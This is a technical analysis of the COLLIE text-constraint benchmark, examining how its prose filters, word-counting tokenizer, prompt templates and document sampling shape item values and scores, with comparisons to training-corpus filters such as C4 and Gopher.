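One remedy is to count sentences again with a second program that works differently, and to inspect every text on which the two disagree. A splitter that used Apache's list would disagree with Punkt about "Hon." and "i.e.". It might still make the same mistake as Punkt with "Ah!", so agreement doesn't prove that both programs are right.

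Reading a few items by hand is less likely to catch wrong target values. Yao and colleagues reviewed five items at a time. If five of 100 target values were wrong, a random batch of that size would include at least one of them only about 23 percent of the time. Even then, the reader would have to count the sentences to notice the error, since the Neith paragraph otherwise looks fine.

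## Filtering out text that is not prose

Unless the pipeline discards photo captions and chapter headings after splitting a document, their lengths and words can become target values like those of any sentence. COLLIE filters text with a few short rules about punctuation and capital letters, but these let some lists and captions through and discard a good deal of ordinary prose.

### The rules

There are five filters:

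- URL: drops any string that contains something resembling a web address.
- All capitals: drops a string whose letters are all capitals, since it is probably a heading.
- No sentences: splits the string into sentences and drops it unless at least one of them contains a full stop and has a length greater than 2. The published rule gives no unit for the length, but characters seem likeliest.
- Copyright: drops a string that contains the symbol © or whose first word is "copyright", in capital or small letters.
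- Caption: drops a string with fewer than six characters before its first colon.

A further rule applies only to passages from Wikipedia. It omits any text containing a vertical bar (|), which often comes from a table.

| Rule | Wikipedia | CC-News | Project Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | yes | yes | no |
| All capitals | no | no | yes |
| No sentences | yes | yes | yes |
| Copyright | no | yes | no |
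| Caption | yes | yes | no |
| Vertical bar | passages only | no | no |

The strings that survive then go through a clean-up, which also depends on the corpus. News strings get none, and Wikipedia strings lose only their section headings. Strings from Project Gutenberg go through four steps:

1. Remove the asterisks or underscores around emphasised words, but keep the words.
2. Delete square brackets and everything inside them, to get rid of references and footnotes.
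3. Replace single newlines with spaces.
4. Reduce each run of spaces to one.

The bracket rule removes editors' insertions as well as footnote numbers. It would turn "He [the king] left." into "He left.", which has two words instead of four. Step 1 also runs while the text still contains newlines. In Python, its pattern doesn't normally match across a newline, so an italic title that runs over the end of a line would probably keep its underscores.

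Another filter applies to the target strings. Yao and colleagues report removing any that begin or end with something other than a letter or number, which should stop a stray quotation mark from becoming a required word. The released passage prompts don't follow this rule. One required ending is "Your body will thank you!", and several others end in a quotation mark.

### Ten short strings

The examples below show what the filters do. The results are inferences from the published rules, and the actual code may differ in detail.

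| String | Corpus | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Photo: a green car." | CC-News | 5 characters before the colon | dropped |
| "Caption: a green car." | CC-News | 7 characters before the colon | kept |
| "Q: Tell me about the new album." | CC-News | 1 character before the colon | dropped |
| "At 9:30 the doors opened." | CC-News | 4 characters before the colon | dropped |
| "That was the end.The crowd left." | CC-News | "end.The" resembles a web address | dropped |
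| "The program uses Node.js." | Wikipedia | "Node.js" resembles a web address | dropped |
| "Who was he? Where had he gone?" | any | no full stop | dropped |
| "Copyright law is changing." | CC-News | first word | dropped |
| "All rights reserved." | CC-News | no ©, different first word | kept |
| "Chapter IV." | Project Gutenberg | some small letters, and a full stop | kept |

The URL filter is so broad because most of its pattern is optional. It allows for a prefix, a second ending, a path and a query, but a string needs none of these to match. The only compulsory part is this:

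```
[a-zA-Z0-9\-]+\.[a-zA-Z]{2,6}
```

The pattern matches at least one letter, digit or hyphen, followed by a full stop and at least two letters, with no spaces. It usually also matches where the space after a sentence is missing, which is useful because a missing space is often a sign of damaged text. The hospital's press release had lost some of its line breaks. If one of them had come after a full stop, the filter would have dropped the whole paragraph, but they were all in the middle of sentences.

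The caption filter is a bigger problem for CC-News, which Yao and colleagues chose partly for its interviews. Many interviews label each turn with "Q:" or "A:", and the filter drops every such line. When the labels are surnames, the result depends on the name's length, so the filter would drop everything said by Smith (five letters) but keep everything said by Johnson (seven). It doesn't affect interviews written as ordinary reporting, with "she said" after the quotation.

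The no-sentences filter probably has the widest effect. The pipeline filters whatever unit a constraint structure needs, so it tests each sentence separately for the four sentence-level structures. A question normally has no full stop, so the filter removes it. It would keep "Is Mr. Smith at home?" only because of the full stop in "Mr."

The sample of 100 COLLIE-v1 items fits this reading. All 32 of its sentence-level items contain a full stop, and none ends in a question mark. One is a question, "Or will we dance on the altar of political expediency again ...", but the journalist ended it with a full stop. This is only weak evidence, since 32 sentences without a question mark could occur by chance.

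The filter would also remove some dialogue from novels. A character's line is often its own paragraph, and a line such as "Where are you going?" would fail. Because a discarded paragraph ends a passage, a conversation full of questions would break into short pieces. The passage items from Project Gutenberg therefore probably contain less rapid dialogue than the books do.

### What got through

Six items in the sample have reference texts that are clearly not prose, or that contain non-prose in the place that matters.

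| Reference text | Why the filters kept it | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| weather bulletin (CC-News) | full stops after every phrase | three paragraphs, each ending in "Light winds" |
| verse extracts with poets' names (Project Gutenberg) | the names are in capitals, but the paragraphs as a whole are not | four paragraphs ending in names such as "A. POPE" |
| citation about a moth (Wikipedia) | three full stops | three sentences without "be", "this" and "and" |
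| entry for a German book (Wikipedia) | a full stop, and a long title before the first colon | a sentence of 99 characters |
| caption beginning "(PTI Photo)" (CC-News) | no colon | at least 19 words, none longer than 7 characters |
| "Apex" disambiguation list (Wikipedia) | its only full stop, in "Super Smash Bros." | a sentence with "2019", "focusing" and "by" |

The URL filter did not match the weather bulletin, which contains ".TONIGHT...Partly cloudy" with no space before "Partly". The pattern requires a letter, digit or hyphen just before the last full stop, but the bulletin has another full stop there. If it had used one full stop instead of three, the filter would have matched "TONIGHT.Partly" and dropped the paragraph.

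The picture caption in the galaxy article also passed the filter, although it contains the label "Credit:". The filter checks only the first colon in a string, and in this caption a long description comes before that colon. Even a caption that began with "Credit:" would pass, because "Credit" has six letters and the filter removes a string only when fewer than six come before the colon.

Here too, items that quote the text are the worst affected. For example, a model could satisfy the weather item by adding "Light winds." to three paragraphs on any topic.

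Of the 100 sampled items, 89 draw on the three corpora, and the six in the table are about 7 percent of those 89. Three of the six belong to structures whose examples Yao and colleagues also reviewed by hand.

The weather phrases, the poets' names, the citations, the caption and the list entries all lack a finite verb, meaning a verb with a tense, such as "is" or "went". A filter that required one in every sentence would in principle catch all of them, whereas counting full stops catches none. The filter would need a program that labels parts of speech, which can make mistakes. For example, it might take "developed" in "a 2019 video game developed by Respawn Entertainment" for a past tense. The filter would also drop real fragments from fiction, such as "But what?" Yao and colleagues say they plan to add grammar checkers and parsers, which could support a test of this kind.

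### Precision and recall

Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of non-prose that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed strings that are non-prose. Making a rule stricter usually raises recall and lowers precision, because the filter removes more captions but also more ordinary paragraphs.

Suppose a corpus supplies 1,000 strings, of which 300 are not prose. Here are two invented filters:

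| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Non-prose removed | 210 | 285 |
| Prose removed | 10 | 315 |
| Recall | 70% | 95% |
| Precision | 95% | 48% |
| Strings left | 780 | 400 |
| Non-prose among those left | 11.5% | 3.8% |

The strict filter throws away nearly half of the good text, but what remains is much cleaner. Yao and colleagues made this choice. They report that their filters remove a large fraction of the strings in most cases, and they justify this by the importance of high recall for the quality of the target values. (For passages, much of the loss has another cause, the rule against passages of only one paragraph.)

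The choice makes sense for a test, because COLLIE needs at most 100 values for each structure and corpus and has millions of articles to take them from. Someone collecting training text, by contrast, may need all the prose available.

Losing prose still has a cost. Let *j* be the share of non-prose before filtering, *r* the recall, and *k* the share of prose that the filter wrongly removes. The share of non-prose afterwards is:

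```
j(1 − r) / ( j(1 − r) + (1 − j)(1 − k) )
```

The strict filter has *j* = 0.3, *r* = 0.95 and *k* = 0.45, so 3.8 percent of the strings it keeps are not prose. If it caught the same non-prose but removed only 10 good strings, that share would be 2.1 percent. Wrongly discarding prose raises the share because the same amount of non-prose remains among fewer strings.

Another problem is that the lost prose isn't a random sample. Filters remove questions and labelled interviews far more often than plain statements. Designers are also unlikely to notice, because they normally inspect the strings that survive. Yao and colleagues revised their filters by looking at selected values and their reference texts, which can reveal captions the filters missed but not interviews they removed by mistake. To estimate the filter's precision, a designer also has to read a sample of the discarded strings.

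### Filters from training corpora

The people who prepare web pages for training language models face the same problem on a larger scale, and some of their rules would suit a constraint test. One much-used collection is C4, which has 365 million documents. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, summarise its main rules:

- Drop lines that don't end in a terminal punctuation mark or that have fewer than three words.
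- Drop documents with fewer than five sentences, or with the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum".
- Drop documents that a language detector gives less than a 99 percent probability of being English.
- Drop documents that contain any word from a list of "bad" words.

The punctuation rule is better than COLLIE's no-sentences filter in two ways. First, it checks how a line ends, so it would have removed the "Apex" list despite the full stop in "Bros.", and also the plywood company's unfinished sentence, which breaks off at "GOLDWOOD". Second, it keeps most questions, because a question mark counts as terminal punctuation. However, it would not have removed the weather bulletin or the moth citation, whose fragments all end in full stops.

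For hard-wrapped books, a designer would have to apply the rule to paragraphs instead of lines. Otherwise it would delete nearly every line that ends in the middle of a sentence.

A second set of rules comes from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reproduces 19 of them. They limit the length of documents and words, repetition, and how often symbols and common English words appear. Some of these rules target the kinds of text that COLLIE missed. "Light winds" appears three times in three short paragraphs, and the moth citation has hardly any common English words. But the Gopher limits are for whole documents. A designer would have to set new ones for paragraphs, since a normal three-sentence paragraph may easily lack several common words.

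Other filters learn from examples. Lucy and colleagues describe classifiers that score a page by its similarity to a "high quality" reference collection, such as Wikipedia or a set of books. They trained a simple statistical model on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of reference text and about as many from ordinary web pages. A related method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and then measures how well the model predicts each new page.

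Such a classifier would be little use for cleaning Wikipedia. Its examples of good text would include Wikipedia's lists and citations along with its paragraphs, so training would not teach it to score the moth citation low. A constraint test needs a classifier trained to distinguish prose from non-prose within the same corpus, and someone would have to label the examples.

A large language model can judge the texts without such labels. The designer describes what counts as prose and asks the model to rate each string. This would be expensive for billions of web pages, but COLLIE-v1 has only 2,080 items, and the model would need to read only their reference texts. It could also recognise a weather bulletin, which no rule about full stops can do.

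*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) calls it an open question whether quality filters help in training, and notes that the builders of some large corpora did not use them. It also warns that a quality filter implies a judgement about which text is preferable, although people often assume it is fairly neutral.

### Whose writing filters remove

The clearest case is C4's bad-word filter, which removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. Dodge and colleagues grouped a random sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic and found that only 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

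The filter also affected varieties of English very unequally. Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to its most likely variety with a statistical model based on tweets and US census data:

| Most likely variety | Share that the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

They recommend against using such lists at all, since the same word can be an insult in one setting and harmless in another.

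Rules about form can also favour some kinds of writer. Lucy and colleagues collected self-descriptions from 10.3 million websites and checked which sites' pages each filter removed. The Gopher rules removed 47 percent of pages in a group characterised by the words "fashion" and "women", but 19 percent in the group for law. Among individuals, they removed 42 percent of pages by jewellery designers and 16 percent by counsellors. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26 percent for Northern Europe to 31 percent for Eastern Asia.

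Lucy and colleagues read some pages from the heavily filtered groups and found lists of product names and specifications, often from sites that had probably relied on pictures. Many of these removals may be correct if the aim is to keep prose, but the filtering still leaves a collection with more law and less fashion. Lucy and colleagues also found that some of the trained classifiers behaved like topic filters.

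Later work suggests newer methods haven't solved the problem. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters, including classifiers, predictability measures and language-model judges. On web text, 13 of the 16 were more likely to remove African American Language, the paper's term for African American English, than the English associated with white Americans.

They also measured how much of it was left in existing corpora. They put its share at 0.18 percent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering, and at 0.03 percent in FineWeb. In FineWeb-Edu, which selects strictly for educational pages, it was 0.0009 percent, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's share.

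These figures need some caution because Deas and colleagues identified African American Language with the same statistical model that Dodge and colleagues had used. Three native speakers checked a sample of texts from C4 and found features of the variety in only 23 percent of those that the model had rated most confidently. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names. A prose filter should remove such lists, so part of the measured gap may reflect keyword lists instead of people's writing, though it is unclear how much.

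None of these percentages applies directly to COLLIE, which has no list of bad words or quality classifier and whose corpora contain little everyday writing. But the Gopher results show that rules about form can change the content of a collection, and COLLIE's rules are about form. Its URL filter is most likely to remove text from articles about software and websites, where names like "Node.js" are common. Its caption filter removes news paragraphs that open with a time of day.

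Leaving out questions probably matters little for constraints made only of numbers. Questions are often short, so leaving them out may raise the sentence lengths slightly, but a model can meet a length requirement with any kind of sentence. The omission matters more for sent02, which fixes certain words at certain positions. If those words nearly always come from statements, the test rarely requires a model to build a question around them. Letting the no-sentences filter accept question marks and exclamation marks as well as full stops would bring questions back.

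## Extracting values and turning them into prompts

After filtering and cleaning, the program has a string of prose and a constraint structure with blanks. It then finds values for the blanks and writes a prompt that states them. Both steps are mostly mechanical, but they rely on a definition of "word" that differs from the ordinary one and isn't explained in the prompts. As a result, some reference texts fail their own prompts when a person counts the words.

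### Two ways to find a value

For most structures, the program measures the string and records the result. For sent02, it splits the sentence into words, counts them, and copies the 4th, 8th and 11th. Yao and colleagues call these measurements transformations. `Count` returns a number, and `Position` returns the unit at a given place. `ForEach` repeats a measurement for every unit, for example to count the words in each sentence of a paragraph.

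When a structure contains "at least" or "at most", many values are true of the same string. For example, a 14-letter word also has at least five letters. The released items use the strictest value that the reference text meets, so "passifloraceae" gives a minimum of 14. For para03, the limits are the lengths of the shortest and longest sentences. A paragraph about a greyhound stadium has sentences of 17, 17 and 15 words, so its prompt requires every sentence to have 15 to 17 words.

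The structure sent04 leaves more choice, because any word in the sentence would do. The program seems to pick three at random. From a sentence about the death of Dido, it took "lock", "soul" and "scene", which appear there in a different order.

The program finds words to forbid by checking each candidate on the designers' list against the string. Yao and colleagues call this sweeping. A paragraph from the novel *Rest Harrow* reads: "He looked at her keenly. 'Do it now. I'll leave you.'" It lacks all three of the paper's example candidates, "the", "and" and "of", so the program could forbid any of them.

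The 14 para02 items in the sample of 100 suggest what the real lists were:

- The first forbidden word is always "there" or "be".
- The second is "this", "to" or "of".
- The third is "in", "is" or "and".

The program seems to have tried only 18 possible combinations, each with one word from each of three lists. None of the 14 items forbids "the", the most common word in English. Avoiding "there" and "this" for three sentences takes little effort, and less than avoiding "the" would. So with sweeping, the designers decide how hard the constraint can be, and the corpus only rules out some of their candidates.

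### Writing the prompt

The program writes the prompt by treating the constraint as a tree whose branches are the base constraints. It fills in a template for each branch and joins the results. The prompt built from the greyhound stadium text is a numbered list with three entries: exactly 3 sentences, at least 15 words in each, and at most 17 words in each.

Rules like these always give the same constraint the same wording, and the number in the prompt is always the number that the checker uses. The English can be clumsy, as in "exactly 2 character 'v'". COLLIE can optionally use a language model to improve the wording without changing the meaning, which turns this phrase into "exactly 2 instances of the letter 'v'". Yao and colleagues considered the rule-written prompts natural enough for COLLIE-v1 and offer the polishing mainly for new structures.

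Some of the released wording is still unclear. One prompt requires a sentence "containing the word 'He', 'buried', 'in'", without making clear whether it needs all three. The rules also put single quotation marks around quoted text, even when the text already contains them. One required ending contains both "'arrowing" (a Cockney "harrowing") and "'Johnnie in the Stalls'", so the reader has to work out which marks belong to the ending.

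Polishing could fix this, but it could also change the constraint by accident, for example from "at least 15" to "more than 15". In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model reword IFEval's prompts. To catch such changes, they showed a second model each new prompt with the code that would score the answers, and had it flag any mismatch. In a trial with 900 deliberately faulty cases, it flagged 898. They designed it to flag too much rather than too little, so it probably rejects some sound prompts.

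### What counts as a word

The prompts for sent01 tell the model to include spaces when it counts characters. The sample has seven of these items, and all seven targets match a hand count if punctuation is counted too. None of the prompts explains how to count words.

One reference text for sent02 is the sentence “Just from last year winning it, that’s motivation enough,” she said. Most people would count 11 words, but the prompt requires exactly 15. This is how the program must have counted them:

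```
 1 “            2 Just      3 from     4 last     5 year
 6 winning      7 it        8 that     9 ’       10 s
11 motivation  12 enough   13 ”       14 she     15 said
```

The two curly quotation marks count as words, and "that’s" counts as three. The commas and the full stop don't count. This also explains why the prompt requires "last" as the 4th word, although it is the 3rd word of the sentence.

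The sample contains 15 sent02 items. In ten of them the target equals an ordinary count, meaning one that ignores punctuation and treats "that's" as one word. The other five differ:

| Reference text | Ordinary count | Number in prompt | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| “Just from last year winning it, that’s motivation enough,” she said. | 11 | 15 | two quotation marks, and "that’s" as three words |
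| Hopefully I can live up to what he’s done.” | 9 | 12 | one quotation mark, and "he’s" as three words |
| He allows a pension of three hundred a-year to Lord S----. | 11 | 13 | four hyphens as two words |
| He also raised concerns about ... Mueller's team. | 13 | 14 | 's |
| Anything you say, of course, ... against you." | 12 | 13 | one quotation mark |

These numbers fit the rules of NLTK's word tokenizer, which Tan and Aarsen set out in *Source code for nltk.tokenize.destructive*. The tokenizer puts spaces around every curly quotation mark and curly apostrophe, so "that’s" splits into three tokens. A word with a straight apostrophe splits into only two, such as "Mueller" and "'s". The tokenizer replaces each straight double quotation mark with a two-character symbol and splits a row of four hyphens into two pairs. Hyphenated words such as "Chester-le-Street" stay whole.

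The tokenizer also separates commas, full stops, dollar signs and brackets, but COLLIE evidently leaves these out of the count. The dollar signs in the Equifax sentence add nothing to its total of 15, and the lone hyphen in "taking place - and regularly too" isn't counted either.

One rule fits all 15 items: COLLIE drops a piece if it is a single punctuation mark from ASCII, the basic character set of an English keyboard, and counts everything else. It therefore counts curly marks, which are not in ASCII, as well as a pair of hyphens and the symbol that replaces a straight quotation mark, which each have two characters. The rule is inferred from the items, but a plausible explanation is that Python supplies a ready-made string of ASCII punctuation marks, and a program that skipped every piece found in that string would behave this way.

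The same rule presumably applies to the models' answers. A person would count five words in `She said, "I can't stay."`, but under the inferred rule the checker would count eight, because it counts each quotation mark as a word and splits "can't" in two. With curly marks it would count nine. The tokenizer also splits "cannot" into "can" and "not", and "gonna" into "gon" and "na".

A model that writes a valid 14-word sentence containing "don't" would therefore fail. Plain statements without apostrophes or quotation marks avoid this problem, so a model with a formal style has an advantage unrelated to its ability to count.

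### References that fail their own prompts

Two other structures, para03 and sent03, also depend on the number of words in a sentence. With sent02, they make up 38 of the 100 sampled items. In 14 of the 38, the reference text does not satisfy its own prompt if a person counts the words. The corpora differ greatly:

| Source corpus | Items that count words | Reference fails by an ordinary count |
|---|---|---|
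| Wikipedia | 11 | 0 |
| CC-News | 14 | 5 |
| Project Gutenberg | 13 | 9 |

Dialogue explains most of this difference, since novels contain far more quotation marks than encyclopedia articles. One paragraph from a mystery novel opens with "I had been asleep when my wife wakened me." That sentence has nine words, but the program counted the opening quotation mark as a tenth, so the prompt requires at least ten words in every sentence.

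A sentence from a Western fails both conditions of its prompt: "Beneath its coat of tan, Grannis's face flushed; but he did not answer." The prompt requires at least 14 words, none longer than 7 characters. A person would count 13 words, and "Grannis's" has eight letters even without the apostrophe. The program split "Grannis's" into "Grannis" and "'s", so it counted 14 words, none longer than 7 characters.

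In three other items, the program's count raised the upper limit by one word, but the reference text still fits. In one of these, the limit rose because the program counted the abbreviation "RC&D" as two words.

Yao and colleagues' guarantee that every constraint has a natural solution therefore covers two claims. The first, that the reference text passes the checker, is true by construction. The second, that the reference text meets the prompt as a person would read it, is false for these 14 items. Because a model sees only the prompt, only the second claim shows that its task has a natural answer.

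The prompt for the item about Lord S---- requires 13 words with "S" as the 11th, so two more words should follow "S", but the original sentence has only dashes there. A sentence such as "He drew a pension of three hundred a-year from Lord S until 1852." does satisfy the prompt, but somebody had to think of it because the corpus didn't supply it.

Few of the 14 prompts are likely to be impossible, because most only require sentences slightly longer than those in the source, which a model can write. As with miscounted sentences, the greater risk is that the checker miscounts the model's answer.

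### Other ways of counting

Other researchers define words differently. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, defines a word as a letter followed by any number of letters, apostrophes or hyphens. Under this definition, "Tom's" is one word, and numbers and punctuation marks are not words. The common Python pattern `\w+` instead matches any unbroken run of letters, digits and underscores, so it splits words at hyphens and apostrophes, and numbers at decimal points.

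Four of COLLIE's reference texts show how much the choice matters:

| Way of counting | Mueller's team | Lord S---- | Equifax | Chester-le-Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary count | 13 | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| COLLIE | 14 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* | 13 | 11 | 11 | 18 |
| `\w+` | 14 | 12 | 17 | 20 |

Splitting "I'm" in two makes sense for grammatical analysis because it contains a pronoun and a verb, and leaving out numbers makes sense for a study of vocabulary. But in a constraint test, the checker should count as a reader of the prompt would. If it can't, the prompt should state the counting rule, as COLLIE's prompts already do for spaces.

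IFEval depends less on the definition because it sets limits, such as the 400-word minimum that Zhou and colleagues give as an example. A 500-word answer would normally pass under any of these definitions. Only an answer close to the limit could pass under one and fail under another.

*Logical AI OS* (Yuan, 2026) provides some evidence of the errors a mismatch in counting can cause. Yuan built a system that reads the explicit requests in a prompt, such as length and format, and checks whether a model's answer meets them. It also counts length while the model writes and requests a rewrite if the check fails. Yuan tested it with small models on 329 Chinese prompts and found many errors in the checker. For requests that depended on the answer's structure, more than half of its "violated" verdicts were wrong.

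One correction stopped counting punctuation toward length, but the part of the system that counted during writing still included it. Yuan then made the two counts match and generated the answers again. In each of six set-ups, 13 to 26 more of the 329 answers met every request, a gain of 4 to 8 percentage points. The size of the gain may not apply to COLLIE, which is very different from Chinese text and small models, but the cause is the same kind of mismatch.

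Punctuation also causes trouble in programs that check answers to mathematics and science questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such programs, reports that rule-based ones fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent were correct. In another, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of one program's failures on answers it should have handled.

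Tests for an exact word count can also pass wrong answers, as tests for an exact sentence count can. COLLIE's checker counts "don't" as two words, so it would accept a 13-word answer containing one "don't" when the prompt asks for 14 words. These wrong passes may not cancel out the wrong failures.

### How the values set the difficulty

Two items with the same structure can differ greatly in difficulty. The sentence "He was buried in St. Veep parish church." produced a request for a sentence containing "He", "buried" and "in". Almost any sentence about a man's burial would do, so the constraint adds little difficulty. Another sent04 item, from a car review, requires "MBUX", "the" and "more". A model can put an unfamiliar name into a sentence without knowing what it means, so this item may be easier than it looks. Yao and colleagues found that most models had little trouble with this structure.

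The difficulty of para03 depends heavily on the gap between the two limits. The narrowest range in the sample allows only three sentence lengths, such as 15 to 17 words, while the widest allows eleven, from 10 to 20. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a 40 percent chance of falling in the narrow range and a 90 percent chance of falling in the wide one (both figures are invented). If the sentences are independent, a three-sentence paragraph would pass about 6 percent of the time with the narrow range and 73 percent with the wide one.

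Small changes in a number can affect whether a model follows a constraint. Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with word limits and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, with "at least", "at most" and "around". They tested the resulting 10,944 prompts on Qwen3-8B and found that changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail. The second limit is slightly looser, so these failures reflect the model's inconsistency more than the difficulty of the request. Testing a single value per prompt is therefore an unreliable way to judge whether a model can follow a word limit.

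The passage prompts have a different weakness, because they supply much of the answer. The 15 pass01 items in the sample quote 50 complete sentences for the model to place at the ends of paragraphs. In an item from a biography of Sir Isaac Brock, the first quoted sentence has 62 words. The model has to copy these sentences and add at least one of its own to each paragraph. The added sentences don't have to be relevant, so a passage with "It rained." before every required ending should pass.

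Yao and colleagues included pass01 to test whether a model can plan a coherent passage, and a good answer does require planning. But the checker only compares the endings and counts sentences. They had GPT-4 rate the passages' coherence separately, from 1 to 10, and those ratings do not affect the success rate.

Punctuation can still cause copying errors. The rule that every target string must begin and end with a letter or number seems to have worked for para05, which uses the last word of each sentence. If a sentence ended in a quotation mark, the program would treat the mark as the last word, and the rule would reject it. None of the 31 sentences in the eight sampled para05 references ends in a quotation mark. The rule probably also excludes a good deal of dialogue.

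In pass01, 7 of the 50 required endings, from four items, break the rule. One of them, `The associations are too pathetic."`, keeps both a full stop and a quotation mark, while ordinary endings have lost their final full stop. Perhaps the program removed the full stops but applied the rule about letters and numbers only to single words.

If the checker compares these strings exactly, a model that copied every word would fail for using a curly quotation mark instead of a straight one, or for leaving out an unmatched closing mark. A designer can prevent this by having the checker convert all quotation marks to one style and strip punctuation from the ends of both strings before comparing them.

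## Sampling documents, strings and values

COLLIE-v1 needs only about 2,000 items, and Wikipedia alone has more than six million articles. The pipeline therefore randomly samples documents, then strings within each document, then the extracted values. These choices affect how many items come from the same book, how often a prompt repeats, and how much a score could change with a different sample.

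### The three stages

Yao and colleagues used the same limits for all three corpora:

1. Documents. The program picks 300 at random from the corpus.
2. Strings. It takes up to 100 random strings from each document, of whatever kind the structure needs. This limit is the per-document cap, and it is there to stop very long documents from supplying too many strings.
3. Values. It extracts values from these strings and keeps up to 100 at random for each structure.

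The items from one structure and one corpus form a group. Ten structures (for sentences, paragraphs and passages) draw on three corpora each, which makes 30 groups. The three structures for words use only the word list and add one group each. Each of the 33 groups has at most 100 items, so the dataset could have had up to 3,300.

A sample of 300 documents is about 0.6 percent of Project Gutenberg and less than 0.005 percent of Wikipedia. It is plenty for estimating a typical sentence length but will often miss rare kinds of text. If one article in 1,000 is of some kind, the sample has a 74 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of containing none.

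The program probably drew new documents for each of the ten structures rather than reusing the same 300 from each corpus, though the paper doesn't specify this. In the sample of 100 COLLIE-v1 items, the 89 corpus-based items (29 from Wikipedia, 28 from CC-News and 32 from Project Gutenberg) come from 89 different documents. If the program had reused a single set of 300 per corpus, the chance of no overlap would be about 1 percent.

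### Four sizes for one dataset

Published descriptions of COLLIE-v1 disagree about how big it is:

| Number | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2,080 | items | the paper's abstract and dataset section, the project page |
| 1,435 | different prompts | the paper's dataset section |
| 1,132 | "constraints" or "instances" | the paper's conclusion and appendix, the abstract on the conference website |
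| about 1,870 | rows | a public copy of the dataset |

The first two numbers are consistent, since several items can share a prompt. The 2,080 items are 63 percent of the possible 3,300, so many groups must have had fewer than 100.

The origin of the figure 1,132 is less clear. The 2,080 items contain 1,435 different prompts, so it can't be a count of those. It may be left over from an earlier version, and the paper mentions an internal version that preceded COLLIE-v1. But the appendix reports that Google's PaLM-2 service blocked two prompts "out of 1132 constraints", which suggests that the models were run on the smaller set. If so, the published success rates, including GPT-4's 50.9 percent, may describe 1,132 constraints rather than 2,080.

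The public copy has 33 group labels, as expected, but about 210 fewer rows than the paper reports. Nothing published explains the difference. Anyone comparing a new model with an old score should check which version of the data the old score is based on.

The groups also differ in size. In the sample of 100, four structures supply 63 items: para03 has 19, sent02 and pass01 have 15 each, and para02 has 14. Para01 has one item, and para04 and word03 have none. Yao and colleagues summarise each model's overall performance as a weighted average across groups. If the weights follow group size, those four structures largely determine that average.

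### What the cap changes

If a sample of 300 documents consists of one book of 5,000 sentences and 299 articles of 50 sentences each, the book supplies 5,000 of the 19,950 sentences, or 25 percent. A cap of 100 sentences per document reduces its share to 100 of 15,050, or 0.7 percent.

Real corpora are less lopsided. Nearly every book in Project Gutenberg has more than 100 sentences and so supplies exactly 100, which means a short novel counts as much as a long one. Many Wikipedia and news articles have fewer than 100 sentences, so the 100-sentence cap doesn't affect them.

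The cap also changes which values are likely. Without it, the chance of drawing a value *v* is the share of all strings that yield *v*. With it, a document *d* that has *N_d* strings gets a weight of *N_d* or 100, whichever is smaller:

```
P(v) = Σ_d min(N_d, 100) × share_d(v)  /  Σ_d min(N_d, 100)
```

Here *share_d(v)* is the share of strings in document *d* that yield *v*. If the 5,000-sentence book had many very long sentences, long targets would be common without the cap and rare with it. Both distributions come from real text, so the plausibility of corpus values is no reason to prefer either.

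### The design effect

Sentences from one book tend to resemble one another because they share an author, a subject and a period, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 sentences from different books. Anthropic's guide *Statistical approach to model evals* makes the same point about reading tests that ask several questions about a single passage.

Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, an idea that goes back to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in the 1960s:

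```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r
```

The correlation *r* measures how alike the scores are for two items from the same document. It is 0 if sharing a document makes no difference and 1 if the two items always pass or fail together. The cluster size *m* is the number of items from one document. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated items that would measure the success rate equally well.

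When clusters differ in size, *m* has to be a weighted average. If document *c* supplies *m_c* items, then

```
m = Σ m_c² / Σ m_c
```

This is the cluster size that a randomly chosen item belongs to, so big clusters count for more. The table applies it to 100 values from the imaginary corpus, with *r* = 0.2:

| | No cap | Cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Values from the book | about 25 | about 1 |
| *m* | 7.2 | 1.3 |
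| Design effect | 2.24 | 1.06 |
| Effective sample size | 45 | 94 |

Even with the cap, *m* is a little above 1, because a few articles supply two or more values by chance.

The 100 uncapped values come from about 67 documents, so the plain average cluster size is 1.5. Using it would give an effective sample size of 91, instead of the 45 given by the weighted average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) follows Kish in calling the plain average a reasonable approximation when cluster sizes are unequal. It is reasonable when the sizes are broadly similar, but not when one cluster is enormous.

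The value of 0.2 is an assumption, since Yao and colleagues don't report a correlation. The correlation could be lower for passing and failing, because models scored much the same on all three corpora. It also depends on what one measures. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found in an experiment that 1,000 rows clustered by document were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. Likewise, the same COLLIE items could be a weak sample of sentence lengths but a good sample of passes and failures.

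### What the cap leaves alone

Below the cap, documents still count by length. An article with 80 sentences supplies four times as many strings as one with 20.

The cap hardly affects passages, even in books. Gutenberg passages average 11.8 paragraphs, so a 1,000-paragraph book yields only about 85 passages. Long books therefore still supply more passages than short ones.

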